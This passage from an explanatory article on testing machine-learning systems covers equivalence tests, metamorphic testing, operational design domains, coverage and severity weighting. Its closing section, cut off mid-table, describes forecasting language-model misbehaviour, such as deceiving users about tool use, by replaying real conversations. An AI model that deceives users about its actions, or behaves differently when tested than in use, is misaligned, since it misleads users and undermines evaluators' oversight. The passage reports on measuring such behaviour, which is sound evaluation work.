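Slices and transformed inputs only test for differences that somebody has thought of. Replayed data can reveal others if the operations staff save it. A data scientist in the 2021 study described being asked to investigate bad predictions in production, but could not do so without the same input data in the development environment. How often each condition should appear in the suite is a separate question that matters most for replayed data and overall accuracy.

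Replayed photographs usually have no labels. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a partial substitute for labels. A second program estimates the probability that each of the model's answers is correct, and a statistical test checks whether the average estimate is lower on users' data than on the test data by more than a set margin. This works if the estimates are accurate on the users' data. Both the second program and the model could make errors on an unfamiliar kind of photograph, so a small labelled sample is still useful.

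Integration tests check the connections between parts. An operations specialist in the 2021 study described prototypes that depended on a complicated data pipeline. Engineers then had to rebuild the pipeline for data arriving straight from a sensor, and each rebuilt step could introduce a mismatch. At the garden, an integration test could catch the swapped colour order that made the app process a red rose as a blue one. The developers would supply a few photographs with the model's outputs, and the engineers would check that the finished app reproduces those outputs.

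The engineers should allow small differences in the numbers. If the model gives a photograph a 0.930 probability of showing a rose on the developers' workstation, it may give 0.929 on the device because the two machines round decimals differently, and an exact comparison would then reject a working app. Lewis and colleagues recommend stating acceptable boundaries or an expected order, for example that the probability lies within 0.01 of the recorded one, or that "rose" ranks above "tulip". Checking only the order tolerates larger differences but can miss faults. If the swapped colours lowered the probability from 0.930 to 0.600, "rose" would still rank first.

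Retraining is another reason to use ranges. A retrained model may be as accurate as the old one but get different photographs wrong, so a test that required the old answer for every photograph would fail for no good reason. *MLTEing Models* therefore lets a validator compare a measurement with either a single value or a range.

### Testing for equal accuracy

The blur scenario requires the model to give correct names at the same rate for blurred and sharp photographs. Brower-Sinning and colleagues check this with a significance test, which the model passes unless the difference between the two rates is statistically significant. A difference usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when the true rates are equal, is below 5%.

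Suppose the model names 92 of 100 sharp photographs and 84 of 100 blurred ones correctly. The average of the two rates is 88%, and the standard calculation gives

z = (0.92 − 0.84) / √(0.88 × 0.12 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 1.74

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, so the model passes. With 1,000 photographs in each group and the same percentages, z is 5.5, the p-value is below one in ten million, and the model fails. A team could therefore pass the test by using fewer photographs. A very large sample has the opposite effect, as with the chi-square test. With 100,000 photographs in each group, the model would fail even if its accuracy dropped only from 92% to 91.5%.

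The eight-point drop matters to the garden because it would push the app's error rate above the 10% limit in the system context descriptor. With 30% of photographs blurred, the app would be wrong on 0.70 × 8% + 0.30 × 16%, or 10.4%, of all photographs.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) points out that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none, particularly in a small experiment. In an equivalence test, the team fixes a margin before the experiment, below which it considers a difference unimportant. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the model passes only if the data make this implausible.

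The garden can work out the margin from its descriptors. If the model errs on 8% of sharp photographs and accuracy drops by d percentage points on blurred ones, its overall error is 8 + 0.3d. This stays within 10% if d is at most 6.7. A margin of five points leaves some room for other problems.

The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction of the difference. It is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, as *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) notes. For two independent groups of n photographs, with accuracies a on sharp and b on blurred ones, the interval is approximately

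(a − b) ± 1.645 × √((a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/n)

The following table compares the two pass conditions:

| Photographs per group | Accuracy, sharp and blurred | Significance test | 90% interval for the drop, in points | Equivalence test, five-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92%, 84% | Pass | 0.5 to 15.5 | Fail |
| 1,000 | 92%, 84% | Fail | 5.6 to 10.4 | Fail |
| 100 | 92%, 90% | Pass | −4.7 to 8.7 | Fail |
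| 1,000 | 92%, 90% | Pass | −0.1 to 4.1 | Pass |
| 100,000 | 92%, 91.5% | Fail | 0.3 to 0.7 | Pass |

An equivalence test can fail because the drop is too large or because there are too few data, and the interval helps to show which. In the second row, the whole interval lies above five points, so the developers need to improve the model. In the third row, they need more photographs. Even if the true accuracy is 92% in both groups, the garden needs about 500 photographs per group for an 80% chance of passing.

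Nobody at the garden would object if the model did better on blurred photographs, so the team can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the drop is smaller than the margin. This test needs about 365 photographs per group for the same chance of passing.

### Paired photographs and the choice of margin

The calculations so far treat the sharp and blurred photographs as separate groups, but each blurred photograph is a copy of a sharp one. McNemar's test uses this pairing by considering only the photographs on which the model's answer changes between right and wrong. If blur makes eight right answers wrong out of 100 photographs and corrects none, accuracy drops from 92% to 84% and the p-value is 0.008. If it makes 12 right answers wrong and corrects four, accuracy drops by the same amount, so the comparison of separate groups gives the same result as before, but the p-value from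 McNemar's test is 0.08.

Developers can use a paired test only if they save the result for each photograph and its copy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in AI models, had 5,000 test items but did not link each item's results across conditions. Its equivalence test therefore had to use the averages of three runs. According to the paper, a paired test on the items would have been stronger.

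Three blurred copies of one photograph are also not three independent observations. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) warns against counting a million data packets from one simulation as a million experiments, which is called pseudoreplication. Similarly, 200 photographs of the garden taken by one visitor at the same flower bed on the same afternoon contain much less information than 200 taken by different visitors. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per visitor and compare those. If the developers want to show that their training method reliably produces models that perform well on blurred photographs, the independent units are training runs, and testing one model on more photographs does not add any.

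The choice of margin can undermine an otherwise sound test. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of five percentage points, which was also its threshold for a meaningful effect, so a result of "equivalent" could not rule out an effect nearly that large. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used two points because that was the smallest difference its 2,000 test items could detect. It advises a smaller margin, which requires more data, for users to whom a wrong action is much worse than a human review.

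*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials, reported the smallest margin that its data supported instead of choosing one. For the fourth row of the table, the developers would report that blur reduces performance by at most about 4.1 points, at the test's 5% error level. The garden's managers could then decide whether that is acceptable. For a pass condition, though, they should decide in advance what reduction is acceptable, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the developers achieved.

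### MLTE and its users

The MLTE process has two rounds of negotiation. After the first, developers test the model against a few requirements, mostly about accuracy. Once the model exceeds an agreed baseline, everyone negotiates again, this time using scenarios, and the developers write a larger test suite. The tool stores the result of each measurement as evidence, compares it with the pass condition and compiles a report. The software includes the garden example as a demonstration called GardenBuddy, which has separate test files for fairness, robustness and other attributes.

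Storing the evidence lets others extend the tests or repeat them, including whenever the model changes. If the results are unsatisfactory, the MLTE process calls for more negotiation, partly to check whether the requirements were realistic. This is sensible, since the first thresholds may have been guesses. But renegotiation also lets a team relax a threshold because the model failed it, so the report should record the original value and the reason for the change.

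*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2026) condenses 163 attributes from three international standards and two studies into a list of 30, to help teams find requirements they might overlook. The list leaves out attributes that developers can test only on the complete system, such as scalability, which depends largely on the computers that serve the model. MLTE uses the list to organise a catalogue of reusable tests, with at least one example for each attribute.

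A survey of 22 practitioners by Lewis and colleagues suggests that such a list is needed. Of the 128 answers about what people test or should test, 24 concerned the quality of predictions, three times as many as for any other attribute. Yet practitioners rated memory use and speed among the easiest attributes to test, so difficulty does not explain why teams neglect them.

The evidence that MLTE reduces failures is weaker. *MLTEing Models* stated in 2023 that no empirical evaluation had yet taken place. A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues reported that users found the tool effective for testing more than model performance and for identifying failures early. In the 2026 survey, all 22 participants agreed that considering quality attributes reveals more problems before production, 15 of them strongly. But the survey was by invitation only, and the statement was about quality attributes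 in general, not MLTE. None of this evidence compares teams that used the tool with similar teams that did not.

Researchers have made such a comparison for CheckList, an older method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. Testers list the capabilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and write up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name in a review, and requires the same output. A directional test makes a change that should move the output a certain way. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make its score more positive. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

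### Tests that need no correct answers

CheckList's invariance and directional tests do not require anyone to know the correct output. They are examples of metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct results are hard to determine. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains the idea with squaring. A tester may not know the square of a large number but knows that the number and its negative must have the same square. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and once someone has written it, a program can apply it to any number of inputs.

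The garden could use all of its visitors' photographs without paying a botanist if a program blurred each one slightly and checked that the app still returned the same name. But this test measures only consistency, so an app that called every flower a rose would pass. If the two names differ, the test cannot show which is wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from the literature and implemented 36, including the rule that paraphrasing an input should not change the answer. In around 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, the average failure rate was 18%. The rate was 12% for answering questions and 32% for identifying relations between things mentioned in a text. For some individual metamorphic relations, it reached 80%.

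The researchers examined 937 of these failures by hand and judged about 62% to be genuine and the rest to be false alarms. A false alarm can occur when a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, for example, or when two differently worded answers are both acceptable. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in the study, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. If the examined failures were typical, about 11% of all the tests exposed a real fault. The three models are several generations old, so these rates indicate how the method performs but not how reliable current models are.

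*LLMORPH* found that the method complements tests with labelled data, because it detected faults those tests had missed. With so many false alarms, a team cannot sensibly require zero failures. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations chosen for the system, running them whenever the model, its instructions or the deployment conditions change, and watching for a rise in the failure rate.

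### Generating tests from requirements

Metamorphic relations specify little of what a particular system must do. In regulated fields, developers have to link tests to requirements. Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing software development in the car industry, requires links in both directions between the test approach and the model requirements, and between the test data and the data requirements, as set out in Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing*. An assessor can then find a requirement without a test, or a test that no requirement justifies. MLTE creates similar links by giving each scenario an identifier that its test cases refer to.

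Software engineers have long generated tests from structured requirements. According to *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026), the main obstacles to this approach are that few projects have well-structured requirements and that keeping them up to date takes effort. Researchers have therefore turned to language models, which can draft test steps from requirements written in ordinary prose.

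Images present a further difficulty because no simple formula over pixels can express "a vehicle in the same lane". *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements with an "if" part and a "then" part, such as "if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, then the driving model must not accelerate". It labels the training images with the terms used in the requirements, selects those that satisfy the "if" part, and uses them to adapt an image generator. The generator then produces new images of the same situation, and a program checks whether the model's output satisfies the "then" part.

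The researchers generated 1,000 images for each requirement and repeated the experiment ten times. A driving model satisfied two of its seven requirements on every image and another two on 99.7% of images, but did much worse on the remaining three. To check for false alarms, the researchers inspected 30 failures for each of the ten cases in which fewer than 90% of images passed. They judged every image realistic and estimated that false alarms made up less than 11.5% of all tests in each case. The share among the failures alone is higher.

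One of the worst results was for the requirement to slow down if a red or yellow light controls the car's lane. In the failures the researchers inspected, the light was red but far away. The model may have been wrong not to slow down, or the requirement may have needed to specify a distance. Either way, hundreds of failed images may have a single cause, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how many faults a generated test suite has found.

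The generator learns from the training images, so its output resembles them. This helps keep the tests realistic, but the tests can also reproduce gaps in the training data. A generator adapted to the garden's training set would produce mostly sharp photographs, so the tests could miss the problem with blur. Developers would have to adapt the generator to photographs from the loaned devices instead, or add blur to its output.

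## Choosing test conditions that match real use

Once the garden's developers have tests for blur, lost colour channels and each location, they must decide how many photographs of each kind to include. This choice affects the overall score even if the model doesn't change. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that distinguishes cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker wants to guarantee a customer in Germany that it is right 90% of the time. The customer hires two testers, who each use 1,000 photographs.

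| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Ratio in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the system and the second would reject it, although both measured correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the system's accuracy there is 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95%, or 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting their own results for dogs and cats by those proportions.

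The weights have to match the mix of photographs that the system will receive, and the number of pets is only a rough guide to that mix. A street camera may photograph more dogs than cats because dogs go for walks. If more than half of the animals it photographs are dogs, the system misses its 90% target.

### Dividing the domain into cells

Before choosing weights, testers need to know the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developers designed it for. The term comes from automated driving, where the domain may restrict a car to certain roads, weather and times of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the domain's taxonomy, which lists the attributes and their permitted ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the attributes affect each other. For example,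 a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, so some combinations of permitted speeds and turns cannot occur.

Testers can divide each attribute into a few values and treat every combination of values as a cell. With three gardens, sun or shade, and sharp or blurred pictures, the flower app has 12 cells, and each photograph belongs to exactly one. *Data-centric ODD Characterization for ML-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a similar idea from the car industry, in which engineers split a domain into "micro-ODDs" and link each to its own validation tests.

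A test suite has full coverage if every cell contains a test. It is representative if each cell appears in the same proportion as in deployment, or if testers weight the results to match. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to demonstrate both properties, because a suite can have one without the other. One photograph from each of the garden's 12 cells gives full coverage but a poor estimate of the app's overall accuracy. A random sample of 1,000 visitors' photographs gives a good estimate of accuracy but may contain none from a cell that occurs once in 10,000 photographs.

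### Testing every combination

Full coverage becomes expensive as the number of attributes grows. Software testers therefore often use combinatorial testing, which covers all combinations of only a few attributes at a time. In pairwise testing, every pair of values appears in at least one test. A driving system with two kinds of weather, two light conditions and two cameras has eight cells, but four tests cover every pair:

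| Test | Weather | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Old |
| 2 | Clear | Night | New |
| 3 | Fog | Day | New |
| 4 | Fog | Night | Old |

These tests would miss a fault that appears only in fog, at night, with the new camera. The share of tests that fail is also a poor estimate of how often the system will fail in use, because half the tests are in fog, which may occur on only 1% of journeys.

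Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured coverage of every cell for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. Combined with nine possible previous advisories, these ranges give 55,296,000 cells.

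The team reduced this number in two steps. First, they ignored the previous advisory and considered only level flight by the other aircraft, because it always flew level in their simulations. This left 192,000 cells. They then removed cells that could not lead to a near collision, meaning a gap of less than 100 feet. Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, an aircraft that climbs or descends by at most 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of about 533 feet, so the team excluded gaps above 633 feet. They also excluded cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically.

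Existing simulations with 1.97 million rows of data covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining cells, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The method's practical benefit is a list of the empty cells that engineers can use to create new scenarios.

The reduction could also hide faults. The method does not require tests in which the aircraft are moving apart. Such aircraft are not in danger, but a network that wrongly told the pilot to reverse direction could put them in danger. The method could also miss a fault that occurs only after a particular previous advisory. A cell counts as covered as soon as one data point falls in it. As Stefani and colleagues point out, coverage shows that the condition has been tried, not that the network behaves correctly in it.

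### Comparing the test data with a target

In a later paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, checked whether such simulation data were representative. They found the chi-square test unusable with so many rows. One of their replacements is Cramér's V, which removes the effect of the sample size n:

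V = √(χ²/n)

In the garden's trial week, χ² was 70 for 1,000 photographs, so V is 0.26. In the example of a million photographs with almost the same mix of flowers as the training data, χ² was 16.3, so V is 0.004. The researchers call values below 0.1 excellent and values of 0.4 or more a fail.

Their other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the target share of cell x and Q(x) is its share of the test data, the divergence is

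D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero if the shares are identical and becomes large if conditions that should be common are rare in the test data. Here the researchers call values below 0.05 excellent and values from 0.5 upwards a fail. Four of their results were as follows:

| Attribute | Ranges containing data | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
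| Difference in altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The altitude data covered most of the ranges, but the aircraft were usually within 500 feet of each other's altitude, whereas the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet in each direction. The two measures give different results for how serious this mismatch is. EASA sets no thresholds for either, so the researchers chose their own and require a rating of at least "good" on both.

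A poor rating can also mean that the target is wrong. The team had no operational records and based the targets on expert judgment. For example, they assumed that differences in altitude follow a normal distribution. They also compared one attribute at a time, which would miss a mismatch in how attributes combine, like the one in the earlier rose and tulip example.

### Probabilistic ontologies

Wiesbrock proposes using a probabilistically extended ontology to model how often whole combinations occur. This is a structured description of the objects and attributes in a domain, with a probability for each combination, or "cell". If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the cell "black dog" has a probability of 1/7.

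A railway line's tracks, signals, weather and crossing roads can occur in too many combinations for anyone to write down the probability of each. Modellers start with marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each value of one attribute regardless of the others. For example, each season has a probability of 25%, and weather records supply the distribution of wind speeds. The modellers then state which attributes depend on each other, and a program calculates the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination.

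Suppose 40% of days are cold and it snows on 5% of days. If snow and temperature were independent, 3% of days would be both warm and snowy. A modeller can add the rule that it never snows on warm days, which gives these probabilities:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 35% | 40% |
| Warm | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The totals still match the weather records. In this small example, the rule and the totals allow only one table, but with more values many tables are possible. For a looser dependency, such as how temperature varies with the time of day, the modeller supplies a curve F(t) that gives a typical temperature for each time t. The program then looks for the joint distribution that keeps both marginal distributions and minimises the average distance between the temperature T and F(t). This is an optimal transport problem, for which standard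 software exists. A noise setting lets the temperature vary more widely around the curve.

The program creates a test by drawing a cell at random, according to the cells' probabilities, and then picking exact values within it. If the cell specifies a "fast" vehicle, meaning 50 to 150 km/h, the program might pick 87 km/h. A simulator can turn these values into images whose correct labels are known.

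Modellers also have to decide how small to make the cells. Under Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, they should keep dividing a cell until every test in it is about equally likely to fail. Suppose a driving system fails on 5% of images in thin fog and 50% in dense fog, and a third of all fog is dense. Its failure rate in fog is then 20%. If "fog" is a single cell and testers collect nine images in thin fog for every one in dense fog, they will measure a rate of 9.5%. Wiesbrock concedes that teams can hardly ever achieve uniform cells systematically, and advises them to make the model as detailed as possible.

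The probabilities also make it possible to set an end-of-test criterion, a rule for when the team has run enough tests. If p̂ is the measured failure rate and d is the acceptable margin of error, the number of randomly drawn tests should be at least

n = (z/d)² · p̂

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if p̂ is below the permitted rate minus d. For example, if the permitted rate is 1.5%, the measured rate is 1% and the margin is 0.25 percentage points, the team needs about 6,150 tests, and the system passes because 1% is below 1.25%. Requirements that allow only very rare failures need far more tests.

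The experimental evidence for this approach is limited. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested a model that recognises attributes of pedestrians and whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that weighted every combination equally produced clearly different figures. Sets that followed the marginal distributions came much closer to the developer's figure, even when the researchers had estimated those distributions from public statistics and their own experience. Adding the dependencies brought the results closer still. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, also found that the composition of the test set strongly influences measured accuracy.

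Wiesbrock and Großmann took all their test images from the model's training dataset. Their experiment therefore suggests that realistic frequencies can reproduce a developer's figure, but it does not show that they can predict accuracy in deployment. In a 2026 report, Wiesbrock names a detailed trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods as the next steps.

### Rare and severe failures

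A representative test can measure a system's average performance accurately and still lead to a bad decision, because a system that is 99% accurate may fail dangerously in the remaining 1% of cases. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that testing against a distribution discourages developers from looking for rare failures with severe consequences.

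An average score gives every example the same weight, so if few test images contain people, errors on those images barely change the score. It also gives every error the same weight, although mistaking a person for an animal is much worse than mistaking a cat for a dog. For a self-driving car, misclassifying a pedestrian is more serious than misclassifying a can on the street. The surroundings can matter too, since missing a stop sign is more dangerous when someone is crossing the road.

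In the following example, a driving system has a good average but is unsafe in fog:

| Weather | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 uses | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 23.7% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 90 | 23.7% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 200 | 52.6% |
| All | 100% | 0.38% | 380 | 100% |

The system works 99.62% of the time, but fog causes over half of its failures. A representative suite of 1,000 tests would contain only about ten in fog, and would have a 14% chance of revealing no failures in fog. A suite with equal numbers of tests for each kind of weather would reveal the problem, but its unweighted failure rate would be 7%, about 18 times the rate in use.

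Wiesbrock acknowledges that averages can hide such failures. In one of his examples, a railway system is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the system roughly meets the limit on average, but its failure rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Wiesbrock therefore applies the limit to each group separately and samples the other attributes as they occur within that group. Wiesbrock and Großmann had earlier proposed including every skin colour equally often in the test set, which would not have exposed the problem here because the average already weights both groups equally.

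### Oversampling, then reweighting

Testers can measure failures in fog precisely and still obtain a realistic average if they test rare cells more often than they occur and then weight the results. If cell i makes up a share w_i of use, and the system fails f_i of n_i tests in that cell, the estimated failure rate in use is

Σ w_i · f_i/n_i

Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend dividing the tests by Neyman allocation, a standard method for estimating the overall failure rate as precisely as possible. It makes n_i proportional to w_i · √(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the failure rate in the cell. (The formula printed in their paper omits the square root.) A first round of tests is needed to estimate each p_i. A cell with no failures should not count as perfect, so Wiesbrock and Großmann assign it a failure rate of 1/(n_i + 1), which is about 2% after 50 successful tests.

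The table below compares three ways of dividing 3,000 tests in the weather example. The last two columns give the typical error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Plan | Clear | Rain | Fog | Error of overall rate | Error of fog rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 2,700 | 270 | 30 | 0.106 | 7.3 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,061 | 649 | 290 | 0.076 | 2.3 |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.095 | 1.3 |

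Equal numbers give a much better estimate of the fog rate than proportional sampling, and a slightly better estimate of the overall rate. Neyman allocation is best for the overall rate, but a team mainly worried about fog might prefer equal numbers.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also advise developers to assign a severity to each failed test. One way to use these severities is to calculate the expected harm. If p_ik is the rate of failure type k in cell i, and s_k is its severity, the expected harm per use is

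Σ w_i · s_k · p_ik

added up over all cells and failure types. Suppose missing a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as missing a can. One system misses a can in 0.37% of uses and a pedestrian in 0.01%, and another misses a can in 0.10% and a pedestrian in 0.05%. The second system fails less than half as often, but its expected harm is nearly four times as high: 51 units per 1,000 uses, compared with 13.7.

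The factor of 100 is a value judgment, and any such sum lets enough small improvements make up for a severe failure. Separate limits for severe failures avoid this, and aviation regulators already set limits by severity. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, is allowed about once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses such a limit to derive a requirement for a model that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The model may fail to confirm a sign in at most 0.02% of taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if at least six detections occur. If it misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time, it fails to confirm about 0.005% of signs, well within the limit.

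But fog would affect all 12 images at once. Suppose 1% of taxi operations take place in fog, and the model misses the sign in half of the images taken in fog and 9.6% of those taken in clear air. Its average miss rate is still about 10%, but in fog it would fail to confirm 39% of signs. Those failures alone would affect 0.39% of all taxi operations, almost 20 times the limit. The requirement therefore has to cover the model's performance in fog as well as its average.

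### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts can often name the permitted range of each attribute but find it harder to describe how the attributes interact. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the domain from recorded operating conditions instead. Their program first removes near-duplicates, so that recording the same condition many times does not enlarge the domain. Each remaining record becomes an anchor. A new condition x has an affinity α_i(x) to each anchor, which is 1 at the anchor itself and approaches 0 with distance. The program combines the affinities as follows:

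α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

If a condition x has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and almost none to the others, its combined affinity is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The condition belongs to the domain if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers choose this threshold using set-aside records, so that the program wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar conditions, such as 10%. If engineers know that some conditions lie outside the domain, the program shrinks the influence of nearby anchors until the combined affinity there is low enough to exclude them.

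The team tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems whose domains they already knew, using 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Over 99% of the test conditions that the program accepted belonged to the domain. But with the threshold set to a target of 10% wrong exclusions, it recognised only 59% of the conditions in the vertical domain and 46% in the horizontal one. The 10% target applies only to conditions like those recorded, and the recordings did not include large parts of either domain.

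A simpler method encloses all the records in a convex shape, which also fills any gaps between them. When the team removed a region from the vertical domain, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of test conditions from that region. The new method accepted 4.2% when given no examples from that region and 0.55% when given some.

These results measure how well the method reconstructs a domain, not whether the system is safe within it. If the garden's visitors take thousands of blurred photographs, the method will include blur in the domain even if the app cannot identify the flowers. It will also exclude harmless conditions that nobody has recorded. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the method as a supplement to expert judgment. They have not tested how well it works when conditions change between development and operation.

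### Unlisted attributes and unknown frequencies

Weighting cannot correct for an attribute that nobody has listed. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures of coverage that De Gelder and colleagues developed for automated vehicles: the share of the domain that recorded driving scenarios cover, and the share of the driving data that fits into the testers' list of scenario categories. If much of the data fits no category, the list is incomplete, but this check can reveal a missing kind of situation only if a vehicle has already recorded it. Failures that cluster within a cell can also point to a missing attribute. If nearly all failures in fog involve one type of camera, the testers should add camera type to their attributes.

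The frequencies may also be unknown. Stefani and colleagues recommend using real data where available, then simulations, then physical reasoning, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these helps, they mark the attribute as undefined. Testers can also calculate how much the uncertainty affects the overall failure rate. In the weather example, if fog makes up between 0.5% and 3% of use and replaces clear weather, the overall failure rate is between 0.28% and 0.78%. This calculation requires no new tests, because the failure rate for each kind of weather stays the same.

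Wiesbrock suggests reweighting old test results in a similar way to match a new domain. This works only if the old tests include every cell that occurs in the new domain. If a cell is common in the new domain but has only a few old tests, one failure among them can change the overall result considerably.

The limits of the domain may not match those of the data either. In the vertical collision-avoidance example, Stefani and colleagues defined the domain as the last 40 seconds before the closest approach, but their data covered a period almost four times as long. Some of the data came from after the aircraft had passed each other, which put them outside the domain, so the team excluded them from its assessment. The data covered only 93% of the domain's altitude range, so the developers would have to collect more data or narrow the domain.

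Narrowing the driving system's domain to exclude fog lowers its failure rate from 0.38% to 0.18%, but in practice only if the car stops driving itself in fog. The car or its operator therefore has to recognise fog reliably, and a limit such as "no dense fog" is too vague for this. The developers could instead specify a minimum visibility in metres, if both the testers and the car can measure it.

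## When language models behave differently in tests and in use

A driving system's developers can exclude fog from its operational design domain. A general-purpose language model writes text in reply to almost any request, so its developers have no comparable list of conditions they can narrow. The same model may help a pupil with homework and edit a company's payroll software. Other businesses build products on it with their own instructions and tools, so its developers learn of many uses only after release.

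The following attributes can affect how a model behaves. Here, "agent" means a model that works through a task by repeatedly using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

| Attribute | A test might have | Deployment might have |
|---|---|---|
| User population | Researchers who write exam-style questions | Pupils, professionals and people in distress |
| Conversation length | One question and one answer | Dozens of turns, with the model's earlier replies influencing later ones |
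| Tools | None, or imitations | Live websites, email and company databases |
| Permissions | A disposable copy of some files | The power to delete the originals |
| Number of agents | One | Several that share a task or serve different users |

Testers cannot divide this domain into cells as they would for the flower app. Twenty tools that may each be unavailable, read-only or fully usable already give about 3.5 billion combinations, and testers don't know how common each one is.

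### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried to avoid listing the conditions by sampling them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. The developers take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and pick user messages at random. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
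2. The candidate model, which they have not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model, the grader, counts each known kind under fixed instructions. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. If the developers release the candidate, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real conversations with it, and they compare the two rates.

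Let h be the opening of a conversation, D_Y(h) the share of conversations with the current model Y that begin this way, and m_X(h) the probability that candidate X misbehaves in its next reply. The forecast rate is then

r(X→Y) = Σ D_Y(h) · m_X(h)

Like the failure rate in the weather example, this is a weighted average, but random sampling supplies the weights, so nobody has to name the cells. The real rate after release, r(X), instead uses D_X, the distribution of openings that the new model receives.

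The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the observed rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

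### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. If a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by up to a factor of five, the observed rate could be anywhere from 2 to 50. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but forecasts can have a high correlation and still be far off. For example, if true rates are spread evenly on that scale from 1 to 1,000 per 100,000, forecasts that are each wrong by a factor of three, some too high and some too low, still have a correlation of about 0.88.

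The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. OpenAI's conventional tests use prompts from real conversations that made earlier models misbehave, and the researchers converted the scores into rates using data from those models. The other comparison assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The table gives the number of GPT-5.4 categories in which deployment simulation came closer to the observed rate:

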